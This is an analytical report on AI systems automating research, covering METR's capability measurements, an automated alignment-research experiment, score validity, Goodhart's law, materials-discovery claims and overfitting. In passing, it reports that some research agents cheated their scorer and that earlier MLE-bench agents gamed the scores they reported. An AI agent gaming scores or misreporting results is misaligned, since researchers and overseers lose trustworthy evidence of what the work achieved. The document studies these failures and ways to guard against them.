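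METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a small randomised pilot on a similar task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because every participant used an AI model, the pilot measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

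### An alignment problem with a score

Most questions in AI research don't have a score as obvious as running time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a score for the question of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. This is a problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. As a stand-in for human supervision, the team had a weak model label a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learn from those labels.

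The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is:

**PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)**

The student is the strong model after learning from the weak one. The ceiling is the strong model's result when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student reaches 75 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. The models being trained were small, so each training run took less than two hours.

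That is a huge gap, but the people tuned published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If each person worked eight hours a day, the pair would have put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked, so the test data no longer counted as held out, and some agents found ways to cheat.

Tests on other data are therefore more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their way of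 drawing out the model's preferences was poor, and they did not try several other ways.

So the agents solved the scored problem quickly, and the success of at least one of their solutions wasn't due only to a quirk of the data. It is much less clear whether they made progress on supervising powerful AI.

Besides choosing the problem and writing the scorer, the team improved the agents' results by giving each one a different, loosely described direction to explore. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches.

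The team's experience during development also suggests that the score is only part of what makes a computer experiment useful to an AI system. An evolutionary search that sees only scores may abandon a good idea because one bad setting ruined the run. An agent can read the training logs, find the fault and try again. The team hadn't tested this at full scale.

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good scores is replacing running experiments as the main difficulty in alignment research. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and flattery. Other researchers had already turned vague worries about these failures into scores.

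### Matching skilled people on tasks with clear answers

The examples so far are single tasks, several of them chosen by the companies whose models did well. METR tests models on a large collection of tasks that people have also attempted. Its main measure is the *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

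This progress has made measurement harder. Earlier in 2026, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Models did worse where the work called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Verifier's law would predict this pattern, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

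Everyday research seems to be harder for AI than METR's tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own work. Without human help, agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a time horizon closer to three hours than to 27. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The coding failures fit poorly with verifier's law, because code is usually among the easier things to test.

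In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at the stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

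*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude then rated the AI's part on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

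Using a company's own model to judge that model's contribution is not ideal, but repeating the same method should at least show the direction of change. The bigger limitation is that the estimate measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so a task that Claude leads may take a tenth of the time it used to or just as long.

Staff surveys about speed also have problems. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey and considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

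Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and had another Claude compare their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

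### Has the field itself sped up?

A field that improves by the same factor every year isn't accelerating, however large the factor. A natural measure of progress in machine learning is *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of ability researchers can get from a given amount of computing. If AI were speeding up the search for better methods, efficiency should improve by a larger factor each year.

The length of task that AI models can complete, called their time horizon, has grown faster in this way. It used to double every seven months, according to Anthropic, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. But the time horizon doesn't measure how efficiently researchers use computing, and it covers mainly software.

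The most direct evidence about the pace of research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

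When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which is more relevant to a claim about a whole field. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The shape of the bend is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no other change in pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. The pace has probably risen either way, but by less than double on dprkay's reading.

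METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Better methods probably caused it, so the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency has probably risen too, at least at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement highly uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points to reinforcement learning as another cause, because it let the same effort produce more progress. If so, some of the speed-up would have happened without AI systems helping with the research.

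The index covers well-specified tasks, so it may be a poor guide to other abilities. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, but these mostly concern programming and mathematics, where machines can easily check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

Even a true doubling would be far smaller than some of the accompanying increases in activity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either.

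The evidence also doesn't show that automated search caused the doubling. People at these companies use AI to write code, plan experiments and diagnose failures, and METR's 80 per cent figure covers all of these uses. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

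## Score validity: does a higher score mean a better solution?

An automated search selects solutions only by their score. When the goal is a faster matrix kernel or a larger graph, the score measures the goal directly. In other fields, the score is a proxy for something nobody can measure quickly, so the argument's second premise, that a higher score means a better solution, needs checking.

A score has low validity when it tracks the goal poorly. This is a different problem from overfitting, in which a candidate gains score from chance features of the data. More data reduces overfitting because chance features average out, but it doesn't make an invalid score valid. Suppose a laboratory ranks cancer drugs by how well they kill tumour cells in a dish. If killing cells in a dish has little to do with helping patients, repeating the test a million times will make the ranking more precise but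 no better at identifying drugs that help them.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) defines *predictive validity* as how well a test's ranking of candidates would match their ranking on a later, more definitive measure if the samples were large. It treats reliability, which is whether repeated tests agree, as a separate matter.

### A better score or a bigger search

A simple model shows how much validity matters. Give every candidate a score and a true quality, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the two are jointly normal (bell-shaped) with correlation ρ. A candidate with score *s* then has an expected quality of ρ × s, so if a search picks the best-scoring of N candidates:

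**Expected quality of the winner = ρ × E[max of N]**

Here E[max of N] is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Correlation (ρ) | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 4.86 |

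If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, expanding a search from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.93. Raising the correlation to 0.8 and testing only 100 candidates gives 2.01, which is slightly better. The winner's score also overstates its quality. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 10,000 candidates scores 3.85 on average, twice its expected quality.

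In this model, a larger search still helps a little as long as the correlation is above zero. A more valid score also matters more in a larger search. Raising the correlation by 0.1 adds 0.25 to the quality of the top-scoring candidate out of 100, and 0.39 out of 10,000. Scientists therefore have more reason to improve their scorers as large searches become easier to run.

The model makes three assumptions that may fail. The first is that scores and quality are normally distributed. The second is that candidates are independent draws from a fixed population. This describes best-of-N well but not tree search, which can reach scores that random draws almost never would. The third is that the correlation between score and quality is as strong among the highest scores as among ordinary ones.

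### Goodhart's law

This last assumption is the most doubtful. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The model already includes the mildest of the law's several forms. Choosing the highest score partly selects for error, so the selected solution is worse than its score suggests.

In the *extremal* form, a higher score no longer means higher quality for candidates unlike those on which anyone has checked the link. In the *causal* form, the score goes up without affecting quality. For example, fit patients tend to do well on a walking test, but hurrying through the test doesn't make a patient fitter. In the *adversarial* form, someone or something exploits a flaw in the scorer.

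A small change to the model shows how bad the extremal form can be. If the correlation is still 0.5, but each extra point of score above 3 lowers expected quality by half a point, the top-scoring candidate out of 100 has an expected quality of about 1.22. The top-scoring candidate out of 10,000 has a higher expected score, but its expected quality is only about 1.07.

People checking the score could easily miss this. Only about one candidate in 740 scores above 3, so a test on a few dozen programs written by experts would probably include none. A long search would concentrate on those high-scoring candidates.

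### What happened in drug discovery

Drug companies greatly expanded their searches long before language models, and got fewer new drugs for their money. Scannell and Bosley report that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year, and that from the mid-1990s automated screening cut the cost of testing them about tenfold. But the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010.

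They explain this with the same kind of model, two correlated normal variables, but calculate how often a candidate that passes a test is a real success. When successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation often matters more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened. The formula for the winner's quality gives a similar result. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raises expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93. Keeping 1,000 candidates but raising the correlation to 0.6 gives 1.94.

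Scannell and Bosley suggest that validity fell because the laboratory models of disease that predicted well soon led to effective drugs. Researchers then moved on to diseases that nobody could yet treat, often because the models for them were poor. Faster screening with poor models does little to help.

This account is plausible, but their calculations show only that falling validity could have caused the decline. Nobody can measure most of the correlations, because that would mean giving large numbers of untested drugs to people. They attribute a rise in approvals from about 2012 to better models of some cancers and rare genetic diseases. This fits their theory, but they explained the rise after it had happened. A stronger test would rate the validity of many disease models in advance and then see which ones produced drugs. They call for a similar test, which would check existing models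 against diseases that already have approved drugs.

The comparison with drug discovery also has limits. A cell test and a patient's recovery are years apart, whereas a forecast of hospital admissions is scored against real admissions within weeks. The correlation between score and goal varies by task, and the lesson from drug discovery applies most where the score is an indirect measure of the goal.

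### Single-cell data

A referee of the ERA paper raised two doubts about whether the benchmark for combining single-cell data reflects biology, and both apply to everyone who uses the benchmark.

The first doubt is whether the cell-type labels are accurate. Several scores measure whether cells of the same type stay together after the batches are combined, which requires knowing each cell's type. The referee pointed out that the labels come from clusters found by other computer models, so there is no clear ground truth. A method may therefore score well by reproducing those models' clusters. If the models had merged two rare cell types, a method that correctly separated them could lose points.

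The referee also thought that the correction probably removes real biology when the batches come from different patients. If one laboratory sampled mostly sick people and another mostly healthy ones, some of the difference between their data would come from the equipment and some from the disease. A program that removes all of the difference will also remove the effects of the disease. The benchmark's measures of preserved biology offer some protection, but less where they depend on the same labels.

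Aygün and colleagues kept much larger datasets for their final test, which guards against overfitting. This doesn't resolve doubts about whether a higher score means a better solution, because more cells with the same kind of labels would have the same kind of errors.

The referee also described a cleaner comparison, in which laboratories sequence the same sample side by side on different machines. Any consistent difference would then come from the machines, and a good method should remove it.

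### Predicting stable materials

Materials science is a better test, because chemists can try to make the materials a search finds. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., *Nature*, November 2023) presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new crystals. GNoME uses neural networks to pick out promising candidates and density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method, to calculate their energies.

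The score measures stability. A compound counts as stable if its calculated energy is lower than that of any combination of other compounds containing the same atoms in the same proportions. Otherwise, it could release energy by breaking up into those compounds. The stable compounds form a boundary called the *convex hull*, and a candidate's distance from this hull measures how stable or unstable it should be.

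GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the convex hull known at the time, and its database lists 384,870 as stable. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". They put the previous number of known computationally stable materials at 48,000.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of entries that were at once new, credible and useful. Their main objection is that DFT calculations of this kind leave out disorder, because they describe a crystal at absolute zero with every atom in a fixed place. At the temperatures where chemists make most crystals, similar elements such as terbium and samarium tend to mix at random on the same sites. A supposedly new compound with the two elements on separate sites would then be a disordered version of a known one.

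Ten entries picked at random from the database all matched known structures, usually ones with higher symmetry than GNoME had predicted. Ten is a small sample, but the fact that all of them matched suggests that the share of matches in the whole database is probably at least 70 per cent. A new composition can still be of interest even if its structure is known.

The symmetry of the whole database also suggests artificial ordering, which lowers a crystal's symmetry by separating similar atoms. The four most common symmetry types in the database cover about 34 per cent of its entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in known crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1 per cent of structures.

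The score doesn't measure usefulness. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. These compounds could be stable by DFT calculations and still be useless to an engineer.

Later work also questions the calculated stability. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) compares two standard forms of DFT on GNoME's materials. The two forms give different results for which materials are stable, and how often they differ depends on the elements involved. The paper doesn't establish which form is more accurate. But errors that depend on chemistry won't average out over a large search, which may collect more candidates from the chemistry where the calculation overestimates stability.

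### The automated laboratory

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix powders, heat them and analyse the products with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds, and the team had checked them against Google DeepMind's database. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

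*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues) concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. According to the summary in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), the critique found that about two thirds of the reported compounds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted ones, and that chemists had already reported most of the rest.

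In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the X-ray data by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. They withdrew four successes as inconclusive and removed a fifth compound because it had been in the training data. That left 36 successes out of 57. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

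The corrected paper still counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the two sides are partly judging A-Lab against different goals. Its 36 successes out of 57 are a good result for a test of whether robots can work out how to make a given powder, but they are very weak evidence that the stability score finds new compounds.

In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues also saw no clear correlation between a target's score, its calculated stability, and whether A-Lab made it. But the team had chosen only targets on or very near the hull. Among candidates that all score well, even a valid score may show little correlation with success, much as height predicts little among professional basketball players. The result does mean that the score gave little help in choosing among targets already this close to the hull.

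Most of the failures had causes that a stability score does not measure. Of the 17 targets that A-Lab could not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. When the team reground the powders by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

In a few cases the calculations were probably wrong. Every attempt to make one manganese oxide, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, produced the simpler compound LaMnO₃ instead. In DFT calculations LaMnO₃ is highly unstable, although chemists have made it many times. With that error corrected, the calculations would show La₅Mn₅O₁₆ to be unstable.

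### Later attempts to make predicted compounds

Di Gianluca and colleagues set a stricter test. They melted elements together with an electric arc to try to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They counted a prediction as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

Three of the 34 candidates passed: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. A fourth formed a new ordered structure, but not the predicted one, and an earlier paper had already listed its composition. Ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones, and 11 separated into other phases. The team used only one synthesis method, so some of the compounds that failed might still form by another. Even so, three out of 34 is a low yield for candidates that had passed the stability test.

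Di Gianluca and colleagues report that other groups' results range from almost complete success to none. Gautier's group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all with previously unreported compositions. Narayan's group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none. Both groups calculated stability for each chemical system themselves, but Gautier's group worked within one family of compounds, where chemists already have a good sense of what will be stable, which may explain its success.

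Scannell and Bosley use a term from physics, *domain of validity*, for the range of conditions in which a model works. Calculated stability seems to be a good score in some parts of chemistry and a poor one in others, and a search across the whole periodic table will cover both.

The same problem arises with AI models that propose materials. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models searched for insulators that could carry heat out of computer chips. All seven found new materials that were stable according to the calculations, but the company lists a plausible way to make only one of these materials. The company is still trying to make the materials in its own laboratory.

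### Raising validity

Combining several measures can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose that two measures each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and that they agree with each other only because both partly track quality. Their average has a correlation of 0.63 with quality. With 100 candidates, that improvement helps about as much as making the search eight times as large. But if the two measures have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their average reaches only 0.53. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can even make decisions worse when it mostly repeats the first and has little to do with the goal. So if several of the 13 measures in the single-cell benchmark depend on the same labels, they are less reassuring than 13 independent measures would be.

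An independent measure can help, as the 34 attempted compounds show. A separate model uses a compound's formula to estimate the chance that it will be disordered, with different elements sharing the same sites. This estimate was above 50 per cent for nine of the ten compounds that came out disordered, and 20 per cent or less for the three new ordered compounds. All of them would have passed on stability calculations alone. The model doesn't predict every failure, since many of the compounds that separated into other phases also had a low estimated chance of disorder.

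Stricter screens leave far fewer candidates. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) requires a material to be stable under two forms of DFT and to keep its structure when its atoms vibrate. Only 109 materials from a set reported as stable passed, and the paper recommends 25 of them for synthesis.

Another approach is to score how easy a material should be to make. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein and colleagues ranked candidates this way and then tried to make some in an automated laboratory. They succeeded with seven of 16 targets, but according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already reported six of the seven. A score for ease of synthesis may favour compounds that resemble known ones, which helps with making them but not with finding something new.

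Different calculated measures can miss the same errors, so the surest check is to test the solution against the goal itself. Researchers should record their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, as the Google team did with its 2025–26 disease forecasts. For materials, someone has to make the compound and determine its structure.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In materials science, one laboratory working at the pace of A-Lab's first run would need more than 300 years to try to make all the materials that GNoME lists as stable.

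Scientists can instead test a sample to estimate the score's validity, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 34 experiments showed a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.7. Estimating it to within 0.1 would take about 220 experiments. The sample also has to include some of the search's highest-scoring candidates, because validity is most likely to fail there.

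## Overfitting to the score and exploiting the scorer

Even when a score tracks the goal well, the top-scoring program in a long search may be worse than its score suggests. It may have benefited from chance features of the data (overfitting to the score) or from a flaw in the scoring program (exploiting the scorer). Both become more likely as the search grows, because each extra candidate is another chance for either to happen.

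### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a program that labels images is right 80 per cent of the time in the long run. On a test of 1,000 images its measured accuracy will differ a little from 80 per cent by chance. The typical size of the difference, called the standard error, is:

**√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points**

A single program's test score is about as likely to be too high as too low. But if a search produces 500 programs that are all right on 80 per cent of new images and picks the one with the highest test score, it picks one that was lucky on the test. The highest of 500 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.04 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 3.8 points. The chosen program therefore scores nearly 84 per cent on the test but will still be right on only 80 per cent of new images.

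| Equally good, independent candidates | Inflation with 1,000 test items | Inflation with 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 500 | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |

The inflation depends more on the size of the test than on the size of the search. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds only 1.7 points of inflation on the smaller test, whereas testing on ten times as many images cuts the inflation by more than two thirds. The inflation is also smaller when candidates differ in true quality, because some of the winner's lead is then real.

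The inflation is also smaller when the candidates are related. In ERA each candidate is a rewrite of an earlier one, and a rewrite usually makes most of the same mistakes on the same images. A test that happens to be easy for all of them raises every score without changing which program wins, so only the errors that differ between candidates matter. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of r, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 3.8 points to 1.2.

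### When candidates build on earlier scores

The calculation so far assumes that nobody uses the scores until the end. An automated search uses them throughout, which in the worst case makes overfitting far more severe.

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can score well above chance on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions if they can make repeated guesses and see the scores. Suppose they submit 500 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 55 per cent. If they reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50 per cent and then answer each question by a majority vote of all 500 sets, they will score about 71 per cent, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers and the vote combines that information. They would still get only about half of any new questions right.

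No scientist would do this on purpose, but a search that keeps every rewrite with a slightly higher score can accumulate lucky gains in a similar way.

Reused held-out data can become unreliable for the same reason. If a team tests its winner, dislikes the result, changes the search and tests again on the same data, those data have started to guide the search. Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst queries the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a program's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they are far apart, it reports the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs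 out, it stops answering.

The analyst can therefore ask many questions, as long as few of them uncover overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the method can handle only "quadratically-many" bad hypotheses in the size of the held-out set, so doubling the held-out data allows roughly four times as many overfitted programs before the guarantee fails. This limit is high for a benchmark with 50,000 items but low for one with 19 integrals.

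A simpler way to protect the data is to give the search less feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told an AI agent only whether each new model beat the previous best, not by how much. With 5,000 test items, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, their method guarantees that the first model's true accuracy is within 2.4 points of its measured accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7. The guarantee holds for all seven models at once with 95 per cent confidence.

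These are worst-case limits, and they loosen as the search grows. For the twentieth improvement in a search of 500 candidates, the same formula gives a limit of 9.2 points, which is larger than most of the gains researchers would be trying to demonstrate. Measurements are needed to tell whether real searches overfit nearly that much.

### Less overfitting than the theory allows

Kaggle contests can be used to test whether people overfit to scores they can see. During a contest, a public leaderboard shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, which they have never seen. If entrants had overfitted to the public scores, many would score much worse on the unseen part. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

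Those entrants were people, and Kaggle limits each team's daily entries. An AI agent can try hundreds of programs overnight. Bertran and colleagues therefore tested agents running a Claude model on eight machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Each agent compared its models on *validation data*, which are separate from the training data but available to guide the search.

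Their test assumes that an overfitted solution is hard to describe briefly, because its advantage depends on many accidents of the validation data. After an agent found a good model, another copy of Claude summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from this note and the training data, without seeing the original code or any validation scores. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals, even with 32 tokens. In one language-modelling task, a strategy with about 30 unusual settings still worked when compressed to 16 tokens and failed only at eight. A note that short can name a type of network and a batch size, but it can't describe the accidental details of millions of words of validation text.

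The agents also did at least as well when they were told only whether each model had beaten the best so far, so they evidently hadn't needed the detailed scores that make the majority-vote trick possible.

ERA's best single-cell program looks reassuring in this light, because one can describe its main improvement in a few words: "run ComBat before BBKNN".

But the result depends on what agents can see and what people ask them to do. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise validation performance above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on held-out data. Fresh agents working from short notes could not reproduce these gains.

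The normal runs also had plenty of data, with at least 5,000 validation items in each task. Many scientific problems have much less, and their data points may not be independent. For instance, six weekly counts of hospital admissions from each of 52 places make 312 data points, but they contain far less information than 312 separate experiments would.

### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

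Agents have done worse on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle contests. An agent normally submits the program with the best validation score. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues (2025), cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), choosing the program with the best test score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

Those figures overstate the damage from poor validation scores. Picking the program with the best test score also favors luck on the test, so part of the gain is the same selection inflation as before. Picking by true quality would have produced a smaller gain.

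Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame several faults for the gap. Earlier agents reported their own scores and sometimes gamed them. Bugs made some programs look better than they were. Programs could also be scored on different random splits of the data, so a weak program could score higher just because its split was easier.

Their own system, AIRA2, fixes the splits before the search begins, with 80 per cent of the labelled data for training, 10 per cent to guide the search and 10 per cent to choose the final program. The agents never see the answers in the last two parts, and a separate container runs the scoring. On 30 contests, AIRA2's average percentile rank was 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72 hours, against 72.7 for the best earlier system. Better agents and more parallel computing account for some of that lead. But AIRA2's rank kept rising over the longer runs, whereas severe overfitting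 would have lowered it.

The AIRA2 paper concludes that evaluation noise, rather than memorised data, caused the "overfitting" in earlier work. The distinction is partly one of terminology, since a program that wins because it drew an easy split has still gained score by chance. But it matters in practice because this kind of noise can be removed with little sacrifice. AIRA2 gave up a fifth of its training data to remove it and still did better.

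### Leaked answers in GIFT-Eval

A solver can also score too high because the answers were in its training data. This happened on GIFT-Eval, the benchmark for general time series, where some large models were pretrained on a data collection that overlapped with the test data.

According to the ERA team's replies in the *Peer Review File*, the organisers corrected the datasets and the scoring on 24 July 2025. On 25 August, because of "widespread test data leakage", they redefined "zero-shot", the label for models that forecast a series without having trained on it. They also changed the training and test sets and now flag entries from before the change.

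ERA did not use the leaked collection, so the leak probably helped its rivals. Its separate programs for each dataset had an average error of 0.671 on the old leaderboard, compared with 0.679 for the best rival. If the leaked data lowered that rival's error, the true gap would be larger.

Leaks can also come from the language model that writes the programs, which may have been trained on the test data or a published solution. The ERA team says it could rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it cited the risk of a leak as a reason not to repeat the test with newer Gemini models, which may have been trained on GIFT-Eval data or solutions posted online since then. A public benchmark therefore becomes less trustworthy over time, even if nobody overfits to it.

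### Which ERA tests kept the search away from the final data

The ERA team told the referees that it had kept test scores away from the search. The descriptions of the six tests support this claim in most cases, but some support it less well than others.

| Task | Data that guided the search | Data for the final test | Kept apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell data | 20,000 cells, plus 20,000 to choose between repeat runs | Six other datasets | Yes |
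| Zebrafish brain activity | 10 per cent of the recording | A different 20 per cent | Yes |
| General time series | The benchmark's validation data | The benchmark's test data | Yes |
| Difficult integrals | 19 integrals | 19 others | Almost |
| Hospital admissions | Forecasts from six dates | Forecasts from the next three dates | Partly |
| Aerial images | Not clear | 420 images | Not clear |

The single-cell test is the most convincing, because its final datasets came from different studies and were much larger. The test on integrals is nearly as convincing, but one formula appears in both halves of the list. Leaving it out would hardly change the result of 17 successes out of 19.

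In the admissions study, the test forecasts had later dates than the forecasts that guided the search but covered some of the same weeks. Each forecast covers four weeks, so scoring the last forecasts that guided the search, dated 29 March 2025, required admissions data up to the middle of April. The test forecasts began on 5 April. Unless the team left the later weeks out of the scoring, half of the 624 test forecasts were for weeks whose admissions had already helped to select the programs. The advantage may have been small, because the search received only scores, not the admissions themselves. But the Hub's teams, who were forecasting in real time, did not have it. The test also covered only three dates, and the rolling model's reversal in April shows that results from so few dates are weak evidence.

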